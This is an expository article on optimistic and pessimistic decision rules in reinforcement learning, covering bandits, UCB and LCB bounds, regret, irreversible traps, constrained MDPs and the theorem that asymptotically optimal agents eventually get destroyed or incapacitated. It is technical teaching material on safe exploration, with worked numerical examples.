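# Optimism for learning and pessimism for safety in reinforcement learning agents

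## Uncertain estimates and two ways to act on them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called an agent learns to make a sequence of decisions from the results of its own actions. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. At first it has little information about which actions lead to high rewards, and often it can only find out by trying them. An untried action may bring less reward than a familiar one would have, and at worst it does damage that no later success can repair.

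An agent can follow one of two principles when it has little data about some of its options. Under optimism, it chooses the action with the highest value still consistent with the data, which favours actions it has hardly tried. Pessimism instead compares actions by their lowest plausible values, so the agent tends to stay with those it has already tested. Even with only two options, these principles can lead to opposite choices from the same data.

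### Arms, rewards and regret

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. The agent has $K$ actions, or arms. Arm $i$ gives a random reward whose mean, $\mu_i$, is fixed and unknown, and pulling an arm changes only the agent's information. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, lists online advertising and clinical trials as applications. In these applications, the arms are the advertisements a system can show or the treatments a doctor can give, and the agent also sees context, such as the web page or the patient's features.

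A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and regret is the total reward lost against the best policy over the learning period. If $\mu^*$ is the highest of the means and $I(t)$ is the arm the agent pulls in round $t$, the regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{I(t)}.$$

An agent that keeps pulling an arm worth 0.55 when another is worth 0.60 loses 0.05 a round, or 50 over a thousand rounds. Theorists care mostly about how this total, called regret, grows. Linear regret means that the agent keeps losing at the same rate forever. Sublinear regret means that the average loss per round shrinks to zero, which is what it usually means, formally, for an agent to "learn" its environment.

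### What the data have not ruled out

The agent never sees $\mu_i$, only the average of the rewards it has drawn so far. A confidence set is the range of values or models that the data have not ruled out at a stated probability. For a single arm it is an interval around the sample average, and its width follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its mean. For rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of $n$ draws overshoots the true mean by $w$ or more is at most $e^{-2nw^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta/K$ and solving for $w$ gives the half-width

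$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error, and dividing it by $K$ splits it evenly among the arms so that the bound holds for all of them at once. The sample average plus $w$ is the upper confidence bound (UCB), and the average minus $w$ is the lower confidence bound (LCB). UCB and LCB are also the names of the rules that pick the arm with the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound, respectively. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) bases its comparison of the two rules on this half-width.

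With $\delta = 0.05$, all the upper bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%, and so do all the lower bounds, but the guarantee that both sets hold simultaneously is only at least 90%. If an agent recomputes its intervals every round, they can also fail in any round. Sentenac and colleagues therefore allow a failure probability of up to $T\delta$ over $T$ rounds for each set, so keeping that probability low over a long run requires a much smaller $\delta$ and somewhat wider intervals.

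### Two arms, one data set

Suppose arm A has 100 samples with mean 0.60 and arm B has 4 samples with mean 0.55. With $K = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is about 3.69, which gives these intervals.

| Arm | Samples | Sample mean | Half-width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| B | 4 | 0.55 | 0.68 | −0.13 | 1.23 |

The optimist compares the upper bounds, 0.74 for A and 1.23 for B, and picks B. The pessimist compares the lower bounds, 0.46 for A and −0.13 for B, and picks A. Neither agent has made a statistical error. B's bounds fall outside the possible rewards because the formula ignores the limits at 0 and 1, but trimming them to that range changes neither choice.

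The optimist's and pessimist's choices here depend almost entirely on the number of samples. Even if all four of B's rewards had been the maximum of 1, its lower bound would be only 0.32, and the pessimist would still pick A. The optimist would pick B at any sample mean above about 0.06. A greedy agent, which picks whichever option has the higher sample mean, agrees with the pessimist in this case but would switch to B if B's mean rose above 0.60.

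Which choice is better depends on what the agent can do afterwards. In online learning the agent keeps acting, so even a disappointing pull of B gives it information for later rounds. In offline learning the agent receives a fixed record of past decisions and must choose a policy without testing it, so information from B would come too late to use. Sentenac and colleagues describe optimism as the natural approach online and pessimism as the preferred one offline, although both rules are close to optimal offline by the usual worst-case measure. The argument for pessimism therefore depends on finer comparisons, including one with the logging policy, which is the policy that produced the record.

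In the example, the logging policy pulled A in 100 of 104 rounds. If the sample means are correct, it earned about 0.598 a round, while always choosing A would earn 0.60 and always choosing B would earn 0.55. A hospital or firm that replaces a working policy has good reason to compare the new policy with the old one, because doing worse than before is a visible failure, whatever the best possible policy might have earned.

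### Ignorance and chance

B's interval is wide because B has been sampled only four times. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge. B's rewards may also vary a good deal from pull to pull, and uncertainty that comes from chance is called aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili might give even odds on both, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while nothing available in advance would let them predict the toss. After a million pulls of B, the half-width of its interval would be about 0.001, but the next reward could still fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

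The same division applies to hazards. The survey *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classifies stationary obstacles as purely epistemic hazards, because an agent that knows enough about its surroundings can avoid them. With other hazards, some risk remains however much the agent has learned.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that a common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data remove, is wrong unless it specifies which data. In Young's construction, a hidden bit determines the label at one location, and every training example comes from another location where the labels are fair coin flips. These examples reveal nothing about the hidden bit, however many there are, but a single observation at the first location reveals it completely. When only a small fraction $\eta$ of observations comes from that location,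 the number of samples needed grows as $1/\eta$. Young works with prediction, but the same problem arises in bandits whose arms share no information, where another thousand pulls of A leave B's interval unchanged. A pessimistic agent can therefore fall into lock-in, where its own rule steers it away from the data that would correct its low estimate of an option, and uncertainty that is reducible in principle remains.

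Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, raise a different objection to the two-way split, which is that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many distinct quantities. They start from the decision instead, and measure uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action under current beliefs. The reducible part is the amount by which new data would lower that loss. This seems the more useful way to think about the two arms. B's wide interval matters because it overlaps A's, so learning more about B could change which arm the agent chooses.

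Pessimism is also easy to confuse with risk aversion. Suppose an agent knows that one arm always gives a reward of 0.60, and that another gives 1 with probability 0.65 and 0 otherwise. The agent has no uncertainty about the arms to be pessimistic about, so if it maximizes expected reward, it chooses the gamble, which has an expected reward of 0.65. A risk-averse agent may still prefer the certain 0.60. One common risk measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the expected reward in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. With $\alpha$ at one quarter, the certain arm has a CVaR of 0.60 and the gamble has a CVaR of 0, because the gamble gives no reward 35% of the time.

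An agent can be both risk-averse and optimistic. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) describes one such agent. Its algorithm estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action, then shifts probability from the lowest outcomes to the highest possible one, by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of times the action has been tried. It picks the action with the best CVaR under the shifted distribution. The agent therefore explores optimistically while it learns a risk-averse policy. In simulations of machine replacement, diabetes care and HIV treatment, it found such policies substantially faster than simpler exploration strategies did. Keramati and colleagues limit the method to settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic. This is a serious limit, because the agent experiences bad outcomes while it is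 still learning to avoid them.

Other researchers merge the two attitudes. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) applies a single utility function to the total return, and the function's curvature determines how the agent responds to both chance and ignorance. This is a legitimate design, but it hides whether chance or ignorance is making the agent cautious, and only ignorance is a reason to collect more data.

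### States, policies and traps

A pull in a bandit leaves the world as it was. In most tasks an action also determines which choices come next, and the standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving from there to state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ now assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Its value is the total reward one expects from following it. Over $H$ steps from state $s$,

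$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)\,\Big|\, s_1 = s\right],$$

and for tasks without a fixed end a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite. A bandit is an MDP with a single state and a single step. In a larger MDP the confidence set can contain whole models, every combination of rewards and transition probabilities that the data have not ruled out. An optimist plans as if the most favourable of them were true, and a pessimist as if the least favourable were.

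When an environment has states, an agent can make a new kind of mistake, one it can't undo. A mistake is recoverable if the agent can get back to a position from which it obtains as much reward as the best policy would. A trap is a state from which lost reward or safety can never be recovered. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. In the starting state, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 every round, while action $b$ leads to another state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does. A second environment is identical except that the two actions are swapped. An agent without prior knowledge can't tell which environment it is in before it acts, so every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of them.

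Pessimism alone does not help here, because with no data both actions have the same worst case. Refusing to try anything new does not solve the problem either. The agent cannot risk an untried action because it may lead to disaster, but cannot neglect it because it may lead to paradise. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

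Most regret guarantees avoid the problem by assumption. Some theorists assume that the agent can reach any state from any other, and some reset it to the start after each episode. Others compare the agent only with what the best policy could still achieve from wherever the agent has ended up. Plaut and colleagues point out that under this last definition, an agent that has entered Hell counts as a success, because every action there is equally good. Kosoy adds that algorithms that explore at random, and achieve sublinear regret in this sense over a broad enough class of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. This matters little in a video game, but for a spacecraft or a surgical robot, the guarantee leaves out the errors people most want to prevent. The remaining options are to give the agent prior knowledge of what is safe, or to let it ask a mentor, which is a human or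 trusted policy that chooses an action on request.

### A separate budget for cost

Many safety requirements concern something milder than a trap. A car that drifts over the centre line usually gets away with it, and its designers still want a limit on how often it does so. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) expresses such a limit by giving each action a cost $c(s,a)$ alongside its reward. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, state the problem as

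$$\max_{\pi}\; V^{\pi}(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}(c) \le \tau,$$

where $V^{\pi}(r)$ and $V^{\pi}(c)$ are the expected total reward and cost of policy $\pi$ over an episode, and $\tau$ is the safety budget. A policy is strictly safe if its expected cost lies below $\tau$ with room to spare. If each step over the centre line costs 1 and the budget is 0.5 per trip, the car may cross for one step every two trips on average. The constraint binds the average, so a policy within budget can still have bad trips, and nothing in the formula distinguishes a cost the agent can work off from one that ends its career.

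Reward and cost are both unknown at the start, so the agent has an interval for each, and for cost the worst value is the upper end. Suppose that A and B also carry costs between 0 and 1, that both have shown an average cost of 0.10 over the samples above, and that the budget is 0.25 a pull. With the same half-widths, A's cost could be as high as 0.24 and B's as high as 0.78. An agent that is optimistic about reward would choose B, but if it is also pessimistic about cost, it must avoid B because 0.78 is over the budget. While it avoids B, it collects no new samples that could lower that upper bound. With one pull left, avoiding B is an easy decision. With ten thousand pulls left, and a true mean reward for B of 0.90, the agent would forgo about 3,000 units of reward to avoid a high cost that B may not have. The agent therefore needs a way to decide which rule to apply to reward, which to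 apply to safety, and for how long.

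## How optimism makes an agent learn, and what it risks

Optimism about reward helps an agent learn in bandit problems because the agent pulls the arms it overrates and soon finds out what they are worth. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, used this idea to prove a guarantee for a rule called UCB1, which needs to know only that the rewards lie between 0 and 1.

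### The UCB rule, step by step

UCB1 begins by pulling each arm once. In every later round $t$ it gives each arm $i$ the score

$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average reward from the arm so far and $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it. It pulls the arm with the highest score, updates that arm's average and count, and repeats. The second term is the half-width from the previous section with $\delta/K$ set to $t^{-4}$, so the chance that any given bound fails shrinks as the rounds go by. Pulling an arm narrows its interval. Leaving it alone widens the interval very slowly, because $\log t$ keeps growing, and so UCB1 never abandons an arm for good.

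Let $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$ be the gap between the best arm and an inferior arm $i$. Suppose that neither arm's average is off by more than its half-width. Then the best arm's score is at least $\mu^*$, and arm $i$'s score is at most $\mu_i$ plus two half-widths. UCB1 can prefer arm $i$ only while those two half-widths cover the gap:

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n_i}} \ge \Delta_i, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n_i \le \frac{8\log t}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

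Each pull of arm $i$ uses up some of this allowance. Once it is gone, the agent pulls arm $i$ again only if one of the averages is misleading. Auer and colleagues show that these extra pulls add only a small constant to the expected count, however long the agent runs. The expected number of pulls of arm $i$ over $T$ rounds is therefore at most $8\log T/\Delta_i^2 + 1 + \pi^2/3$. Each pull adds $\Delta_i$ to the regret, so the regret from arm $i$ grows like $8\log T/\Delta_i$.

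With a gap of 0.05 and a million rounds, the bound allows about 44,200 pulls of the inferior arm, losing about 2,200 units of reward. An agent that always pulled the wrong arm would lose 50,000. Extending the run to a trillion rounds only doubles the 44,200. Over the first thousand rounds, though, the bound allows about 22,000 pulls, more than the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing useful for short runs with small gaps.

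No learner can do much better in the long run. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that a strategy that does well on every set of arms must pull each inferior arm at least $\log T/D$ times in the limit, where $D$ measures how much that arm's reward distribution differs from the best arm's. The constant multiplying $\log T$ in UCB1's bound is at least 16 times the minimum of $1/D$, and UCB2, a more complicated variant, removes most of the excess.

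An agent can also get logarithmic regret without optimism. Auer and colleagues prove a similar bound for a greedy agent that explores at random with probability proportional to $1/t$. In their simulations of 100,000 rounds, a well-tuned version of this agent almost always did best, but its performance fell quickly when the tuning was wrong, and no single setting worked for all the problems they tried. If the exploration probability stays constant, regret grows linearly.

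### Errors that correct themselves

An optimistic agent can greatly overestimate an action's value without losing much reward. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that there is no regret if the optimism is well placed, and that the agent quickly learns to avoid the action if it is misplaced. In the earlier two-arm example, the optimist chose the barely tested arm B over arm A. If B's average stays at 0.55 and the intervals follow the same formula, B's upper bound drops below A's after 50 more pulls. If A is worth 0.60 and B is worth 0.55, the agent has lost 2.5 units of reward by choosing B for those pulls. A pessimist that underestimates B never makes them.

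Extending this to an MDP is harder because the agent may have to plan a path through several states to reach the action it wants to test. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) gives an algorithm for this, UCRL2, which aims to maximize average reward per step in a task that never ends or resets.

UCRL2 works in episodes of varying length, which are only the periods between revisions of its plan. At the start of each episode, it counts how often it has taken each action in each state, and estimates the mean reward and the probability of each next state. It then builds a confidence set around each estimate, and these sets together define a confidence set of whole models.

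UCRL2 picks, approximately, the one of these models whose best policy earns the highest average reward, and it computes that policy at the same time. It does this with extended value iteration, which repeatedly updates a value for every state. For each action, the update uses the highest plausible reward and shifts as much probability as the confidence set permits from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. The agent follows the resulting policy until it has taken some action in some state as often during the current episode as in all earlier episodes combined, and then it recalculates.

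If the plan leads somewhere disappointing, the visits themselves tighten the confidence sets that made it look attractive. The cost of the disappointment depends on how long the agent takes to get back. Jaksch and colleagues measure this with the diameter $D$: for each pair of states, take the expected number of steps that the fastest policy needs to get from one to the other, and let $D$ be the largest of these numbers. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret of UCRL2 is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

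$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)}.$$

This bound is sublinear in $T$, but its constants are large. For a task with ten states, two actions and a diameter of 10, the formula guarantees an average loss below 0.1 per step, at 95% confidence, only after about 130 billion steps. This worst-case guarantee is useful mainly for showing what the difficulty of learning depends on.

In the proof, the values of any two states differ by at most the diameter $D$. If the gap were larger, an agent in the worse state could walk to the better one in $D$ steps on average, missing at most one unit of reward per step, and do better than the worse state's supposed value. This bound limits the damage from a wrong belief about where an action leads, and it is where the proof assumes that mistakes are recoverable. Jaksch and colleagues write that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting bounds, because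 exploration can carry the learner into a bad part of the MDP.

Later researchers tightened the regret bound but still assumed a finite diameter. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) presents an algorithm whose regret grows as $\sqrt{DSAT}$, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound that Jaksch and colleagues proved for every algorithm. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) makes the same assumption, since a communicating MDP is one with a finite diameter.

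Optimism can fail when the diameter is infinite, even if nothing is dangerous. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) studies tasks whose state space includes states that no policy can reach. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, designers usually count every combination of position and speed as a state, including a car at the left edge of the track moving right at full speed, which is physically impossible. An optimistic agent has no data from such a state, so it assumes the maximum reward there and a small chance of reaching it. More data shrink that chance but never bring it to zero, and over an endless future even a small chance of permanent maximum reward looks worth pursuing. The agent therefore never stops trying to reach the state, and its regret grows linearly.

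Their algorithm, TUCRL, avoids this by treating a transition to an unvisited state as impossible once the agent has tried the relevant action often enough without seeing it. The required number of tries rises over time, so the agent later reconsiders whether the transition is possible. TUCRL requires the agent to start among states that it can move between freely, so its guarantee allows for unreachable states but doesn't cover places the agent can't get out of.

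### When the agent can't recover

Suppose an agent faces ten untried actions, each with an independent 1% chance of permanent ruin. If it tries each action once, its chance of ruin is $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$. The optimist's rule does not account for this risk, because the upper bound on an untried action's value is the same whether or not the action might be ruinous.

If the 1% expresses ignorance about whether each action is always ruinous or always harmless, an agent that survives all ten knows that they are harmless and faces no further risk from them. If each attempt instead carries a fresh 1% chance of ruin, the cumulative risk keeps growing, reaching 63% after a hundred attempts. To establish at 95% confidence that an action's chance of ruin is below 1%, an agent needs 299 attempts without ruin. An action whose chance is exactly 1% would ruin about 95% of the agents that tried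 to collect that evidence, and an optimistic agent that underestimated this kind of risk would discover its error only by being ruined.

Efficient learning makes some of this exposure unavoidable. Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. By Lai and Robbins's lower bound, an efficient learner must pull the inferior arm about 37 times over 100,000 rounds, though this figure is approximate because the bound holds only in the limit. If each of those pulls also carried an unsuspected 1% chance of ruin, even a learner that made only the minimum 37 would face a 31% chance of ruin.

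### Curiosity and the cat

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that for one broad class of agents the corresponding probability is 1. The environment can be any whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. It need not have a finite set of states, it may depend on the whole history and change over time, and it never restarts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, rescaled so that 1 means maximum reward forever. $V^*_{\nu}$ is the highest value any policy could achieve from that point.

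An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

$$V^*_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this shortfall over time goes to zero:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left[V^*_{\nu}(h_{<k}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<k})\right] \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

In a bandit with one good arm and one bad one, strong optimality requires the probability of choosing the good arm to approach 1. Weak optimality requires only that the fraction of pulls on the good arm approach 1, so the agent may still explore in occasional bouts.

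Both definitions measure the agent's performance from its current situation, so an agent in a trap passes, as it does under the regret definition that Plaut and colleagues criticize. This standard is much lower than sublinear regret against the best policy from the start. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed the first agent to satisfy the strong definition, at least in theory. It explores more often when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in.

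The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven. Under this assumption, the agent's value never approaches 1, so the agent can't receive near-maximum rewards forever. It may still receive maximum reward infinitely often, as long as those rewards don't fill most of the period it cares about.

From this, Cohen and colleagues derive a "Try Everything" lemma. If a recognizable situation keeps recurring, then for any computable course of action and any length of time, a strongly optimal agent will follow that course from that situation for that long, infinitely many times.

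The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a strongly optimal agent follows some course of action five times and then never again, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Imagine a second computable environment, identical to the true one except that a sixth try brings maximum reward forever. In this environment, the best achievable value at every such opportunity is 1. But the agent never makes the sixth try, so it sees exactly what it would see in the true environment, and its value stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption. The agent therefore falls short of the optimum again and again in a computable environment, which contradicts strong optimality.

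One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. A strongly optimal agent would have to jump and keep jumping for as long as it was able to.

An event remains accessible if, in some recurring situation, the agent has a course of action of fixed length that would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$. By the lemma, the agent takes that course infinitely often. The chance that the event still hasn't happened after $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. This proves the main theorem, that with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The conclusion for weakly optimal agents is slightly weaker, that every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning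 accessible in situations that make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

### What "destroyed or incapacitated" means

The title comes from applying the theorem to the event "the agent gets destroyed". Cohen and colleagues leave destruction undefined because the proof works for any event. A reader may take it to mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. An agent is incapacitated if its destruction has become inaccessible to it. Cohen and colleagues argue that incapacitation would be a huge loss for a capable agent in the real world, because almost any useful freedom includes the means to harm oneself. They give the example of psychiatric hospitals, which have to consider whether patients could harm themselves with pens.

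But the word "incapacitated" covers more than this. As they acknowledge, a chess program that can't destroy itself counts as incapacitated, though it has lost nothing. An agent would also count as incapacitated if engineers steadily removed the hazards around it, until no course of action kept a fixed chance of destroying it. The theorem only rules out an agent that goes on forever with destruction within reach and is never destroyed, so it doesn't show that every agent ends up destroyed or harmed.

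The guarantee of eventual destruction also includes no time limit. The 2019 paper points out that an agent exploring with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores infinitely often. Such an agent takes only about 14 exploratory actions in its first million steps and about 28 in its first trillion, so the guarantee may mean little for a machine that runs for ten years.

### Which agents the theorem covers

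The proof depends on the imagined environment in which one more try leads to heaven. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent whose designers let it rule out that environment, and most practical learners do rule it out. UCB1 treats each arm's mean as fixed, so its guarantee doesn't cover a reward that jumps to the maximum after the sixth pull. The guarantees for UCRL2 are likewise limited to finite MDPs. Simple random exploration also reaches optimality only in restricted classes of environments, because it can miss effects that appear more and more rarely. If engineers train a system in a simulator and then deploy it with a fixed policy, it doesn't explore after deployment and has no guarantee of becoming optimal in every environment.

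A learner can be unsafe even if the theorem doesn't cover it. UCB1 never stops returning to any arm, so if each pull of some arm carries a fixed chance of ruin, the agent will eventually be ruined, even if it imagines no heavens. Kosoy's observation about sublinear regret, described in the previous section, applies to ordinary MDPs too. Cohen and colleagues also ran approximations of three asymptotically optimal agents on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap with a penalty of 30 per step forever. The agents explored until they fell into a trap. This isn't surprising with traps that common, but the agents explored even though their prior beliefs included the possibility of traps.

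Cohen and colleagues anticipate the objection that researchers normally assume ergodicity, meaning that under a suitable policy the agent can get from any state to any other. They respond that such an environment contains no real danger, so the assumption removes the problem that safe exploration is meant to solve. An algorithm usually does only slightly worse when its designers assume the wrong kind of noise, but it can fail catastrophically when they wrongly assume that every mistake is reversible, because their assumptions rule out catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues draw a comparison with parents, who keep a child's surroundings close to ergodic for years so that the child may break an arm but not a neck.

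This reply is a convincing criticism of the assumption. Whether the diameter is finite depends on the particular environment, so someone has to check that it is, or make it so with resets, barriers or supervision. The theorem is less convincing as a forecast for practical systems, because it applies to agents guaranteed to be optimal in every computable environment, and no designer needs to offer that guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give it up themselves in the agent they propose, which leaves exploration to a mentor.

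AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal because it may decide that it has explored enough and stop. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a similar but simpler agent that has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a probability of one half that this step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the very start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to about 99%, and another try is worth at most 0.455. The agent then returns to the safe action permanently. If the other action starts to give rewards at step 200, the agent never finds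 out and loses 0.5 reward on every step from then on.

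## How pessimism protects an agent, and why it can stop learning

In the last example, the agent lost reward by giving up on an uncertain action that it still had time to try again. An offline agent has no later tries, so it gains nothing from an action whose only benefit is information. Pessimism does well offline, for reasons that also explain why it can fail when an agent keeps acting.

### Choosing from a fixed record

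Suppose the record covers one good arm with a true mean of 0.60, sampled 100 times, and fifty bad arms with a true mean of 0.40, sampled four times each. Every reward is 0 or 1. Each bad arm has an 18% chance of at least three successes in four tries, so at least one of them almost certainly has a sample mean of 0.75 or more. A greedy agent therefore chooses a bad arm more than 99% of the time, and estimates its mean reward at 0.75 or more when the true mean is 0.40. Each estimate is unbiased, but the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high by chance. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

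The LCB rule subtracts each arm's half-width from its sample mean and picks the arm with the highest result. With $K = 51$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the half-width is 0.93 for an arm with four samples and 0.19 for the good arm. Even a bad arm that succeeds in all four samples has a lower bound of only 0.07, while the good arm's is about 0.41, so the LCB rule picks the good arm. The UCB rule adds the half-widths instead and picks a bad arm almost every time.

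A short argument turns this into a guarantee. Let $w_i$ be the half-width for arm $i$, let $c$ be the arm that the LCB rule chooses, and let $j$ be any other arm. If every true mean lies inside its interval, then

$$\mu_c \;\ge\; \hat\mu_c - w_c \;\ge\; \hat\mu_j - w_j \;\ge\; \mu_j - 2w_j,$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the sample mean. The first step holds because the chosen arm's true mean is above its lower bound. The second holds because the agent chose the highest lower bound, and the third because arm $j$'s sample mean falls short of its true mean by at most $w_j$. The chosen arm is therefore at most $2w_j$ worse than arm $j$, whichever arm $j$ is. If the data cover some arm well, the pessimist does nearly as well as that arm, however many poorly sampled arms the record also contains.

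In the earlier two-arm example, this guarantees that the pessimist's choice is at most 0.27 worse than A, and 10,000 samples of A would reduce that to 0.027. For B the bound is 1.36, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give the same argument for the best arm in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, and believe it was already folklore. They note that the argument doesn't depend on the structure of the problem, so $c$ and $j$ can also be whole policies in an MDP.

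Averaging the guarantee over the arms in the record also gives a comparison with the logging policy. If the record contains $m_i$ samples of arm $i$ and $m$ in total, the pessimist's expected reward per round falls below the logging policy's by at most

$$\sum_i \frac{m_i}{m}\,2w_i = \frac{\sum_i \sqrt{m_i}}{m}\sqrt{2\log(K/\delta)}.$$

Sentenac and colleagues use this quantity to measure how uncertain the logging policy's value is. It is 0.31 for the two-arm record and would be 0.031 for a record a hundred times as large.

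The same reasoning applied to the UCB rule gives $\mu_c \ge \mu_j - 2w_c$. An optimist's possible loss therefore depends on its uncertainty about the arm it chose, while a pessimist's depends on its uncertainty about the arm it passed over. Offline, the optimist's guarantee is weak because the UCB rule favors arms with wide intervals. Online, pulling the chosen arm narrows the interval that bounds the optimist's loss, but a pessimist's pulls may leave the interval that bounds its loss as wide as before.

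### Is pessimism the right rule offline?

Xiao and colleagues compare the rules by their simple regret, the expected gap between the best arm and the one arm the rule finally selects. They study all rules that pick the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of samples of arm $i$. A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, a positive $\alpha$ an optimistic one, and $\alpha = 0$ the greedy rule. They prove that, for any $\alpha$ between the LCB and UCB values, the worst-case regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log(K/\delta)/n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of samples of the least-sampled arm. They also prove that no rule can improve on $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ by more than a constant factor. The optimistic, greedy and pessimistic rules are therefore all minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, meaning that none has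 a substantially better worst case than the others.

This result arises because the worst case for any rule involves the least-sampled arm, which may be slightly better or slightly worse than the rest. The data are not enough to determine which, so an optimistic agent chooses wrongly if the arm is worse, and a pessimistic agent does if it is better.

The rules differ on particular problems. LCB does well if the record contains many samples of at least one good arm. UCB does well if there is a good arm and the record contains many samples of every arm worse than it, so that no bad arm still looks promising. Greedy needs both conditions to hold. Records of human decisions seem more likely to meet LCB's condition, since a competent doctor or firm mostly repeats what works and rarely tests every bad option thoroughly.

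Xiao and colleagues support this with a calculation in which a random subset of the arms has unlimited samples and every other arm has one. With ten arms, five of them well sampled, LCB has a smaller regret bound than UCB in at least 99.6% of cases. With two arms, this is guaranteed in only half of cases. In their simulations, each rule was also best on half of the two-arm problems, and LCB's share approached 100% as the number of arms grew. These percentages depend on the assumption that the well-sampled arms are chosen at random. If the people who collected the data had avoided the good arms, UCB would have the advantage.

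They also prove that no rule can be close to the best achievable on every problem. A rule that favours arm 1 makes far fewer errors when arm 1 is better, and a rule that favours arm 2 does the same on the mirror-image problem. On one of these two problems, any single rule has a larger regret than the rule that favours the better arm, by a factor that grows without limit as the data grow. This is a weaker objection than the ratio suggests, because the two arms in the construction differ by at least 0.5 and both regrets shrink exponentially, so the difference in actual loss is tiny.

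Pessimism provably does better under a different criterion, which divides the regret on each problem by the difficulty of predicting the best arm's value. That difficulty is the error in estimating the value when the best arm is already known, so it is small when the record contains many samples of that arm. LCB's regret stays within a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}$ of this error, where $n$ is the total number of samples. For UCB and greedy, the ratio exceeds any such limit on some records. The divisor measures only how hard it is to predict one arm's value, although Sentenac and colleagues summarize it as the difficulty of learning the best policy.

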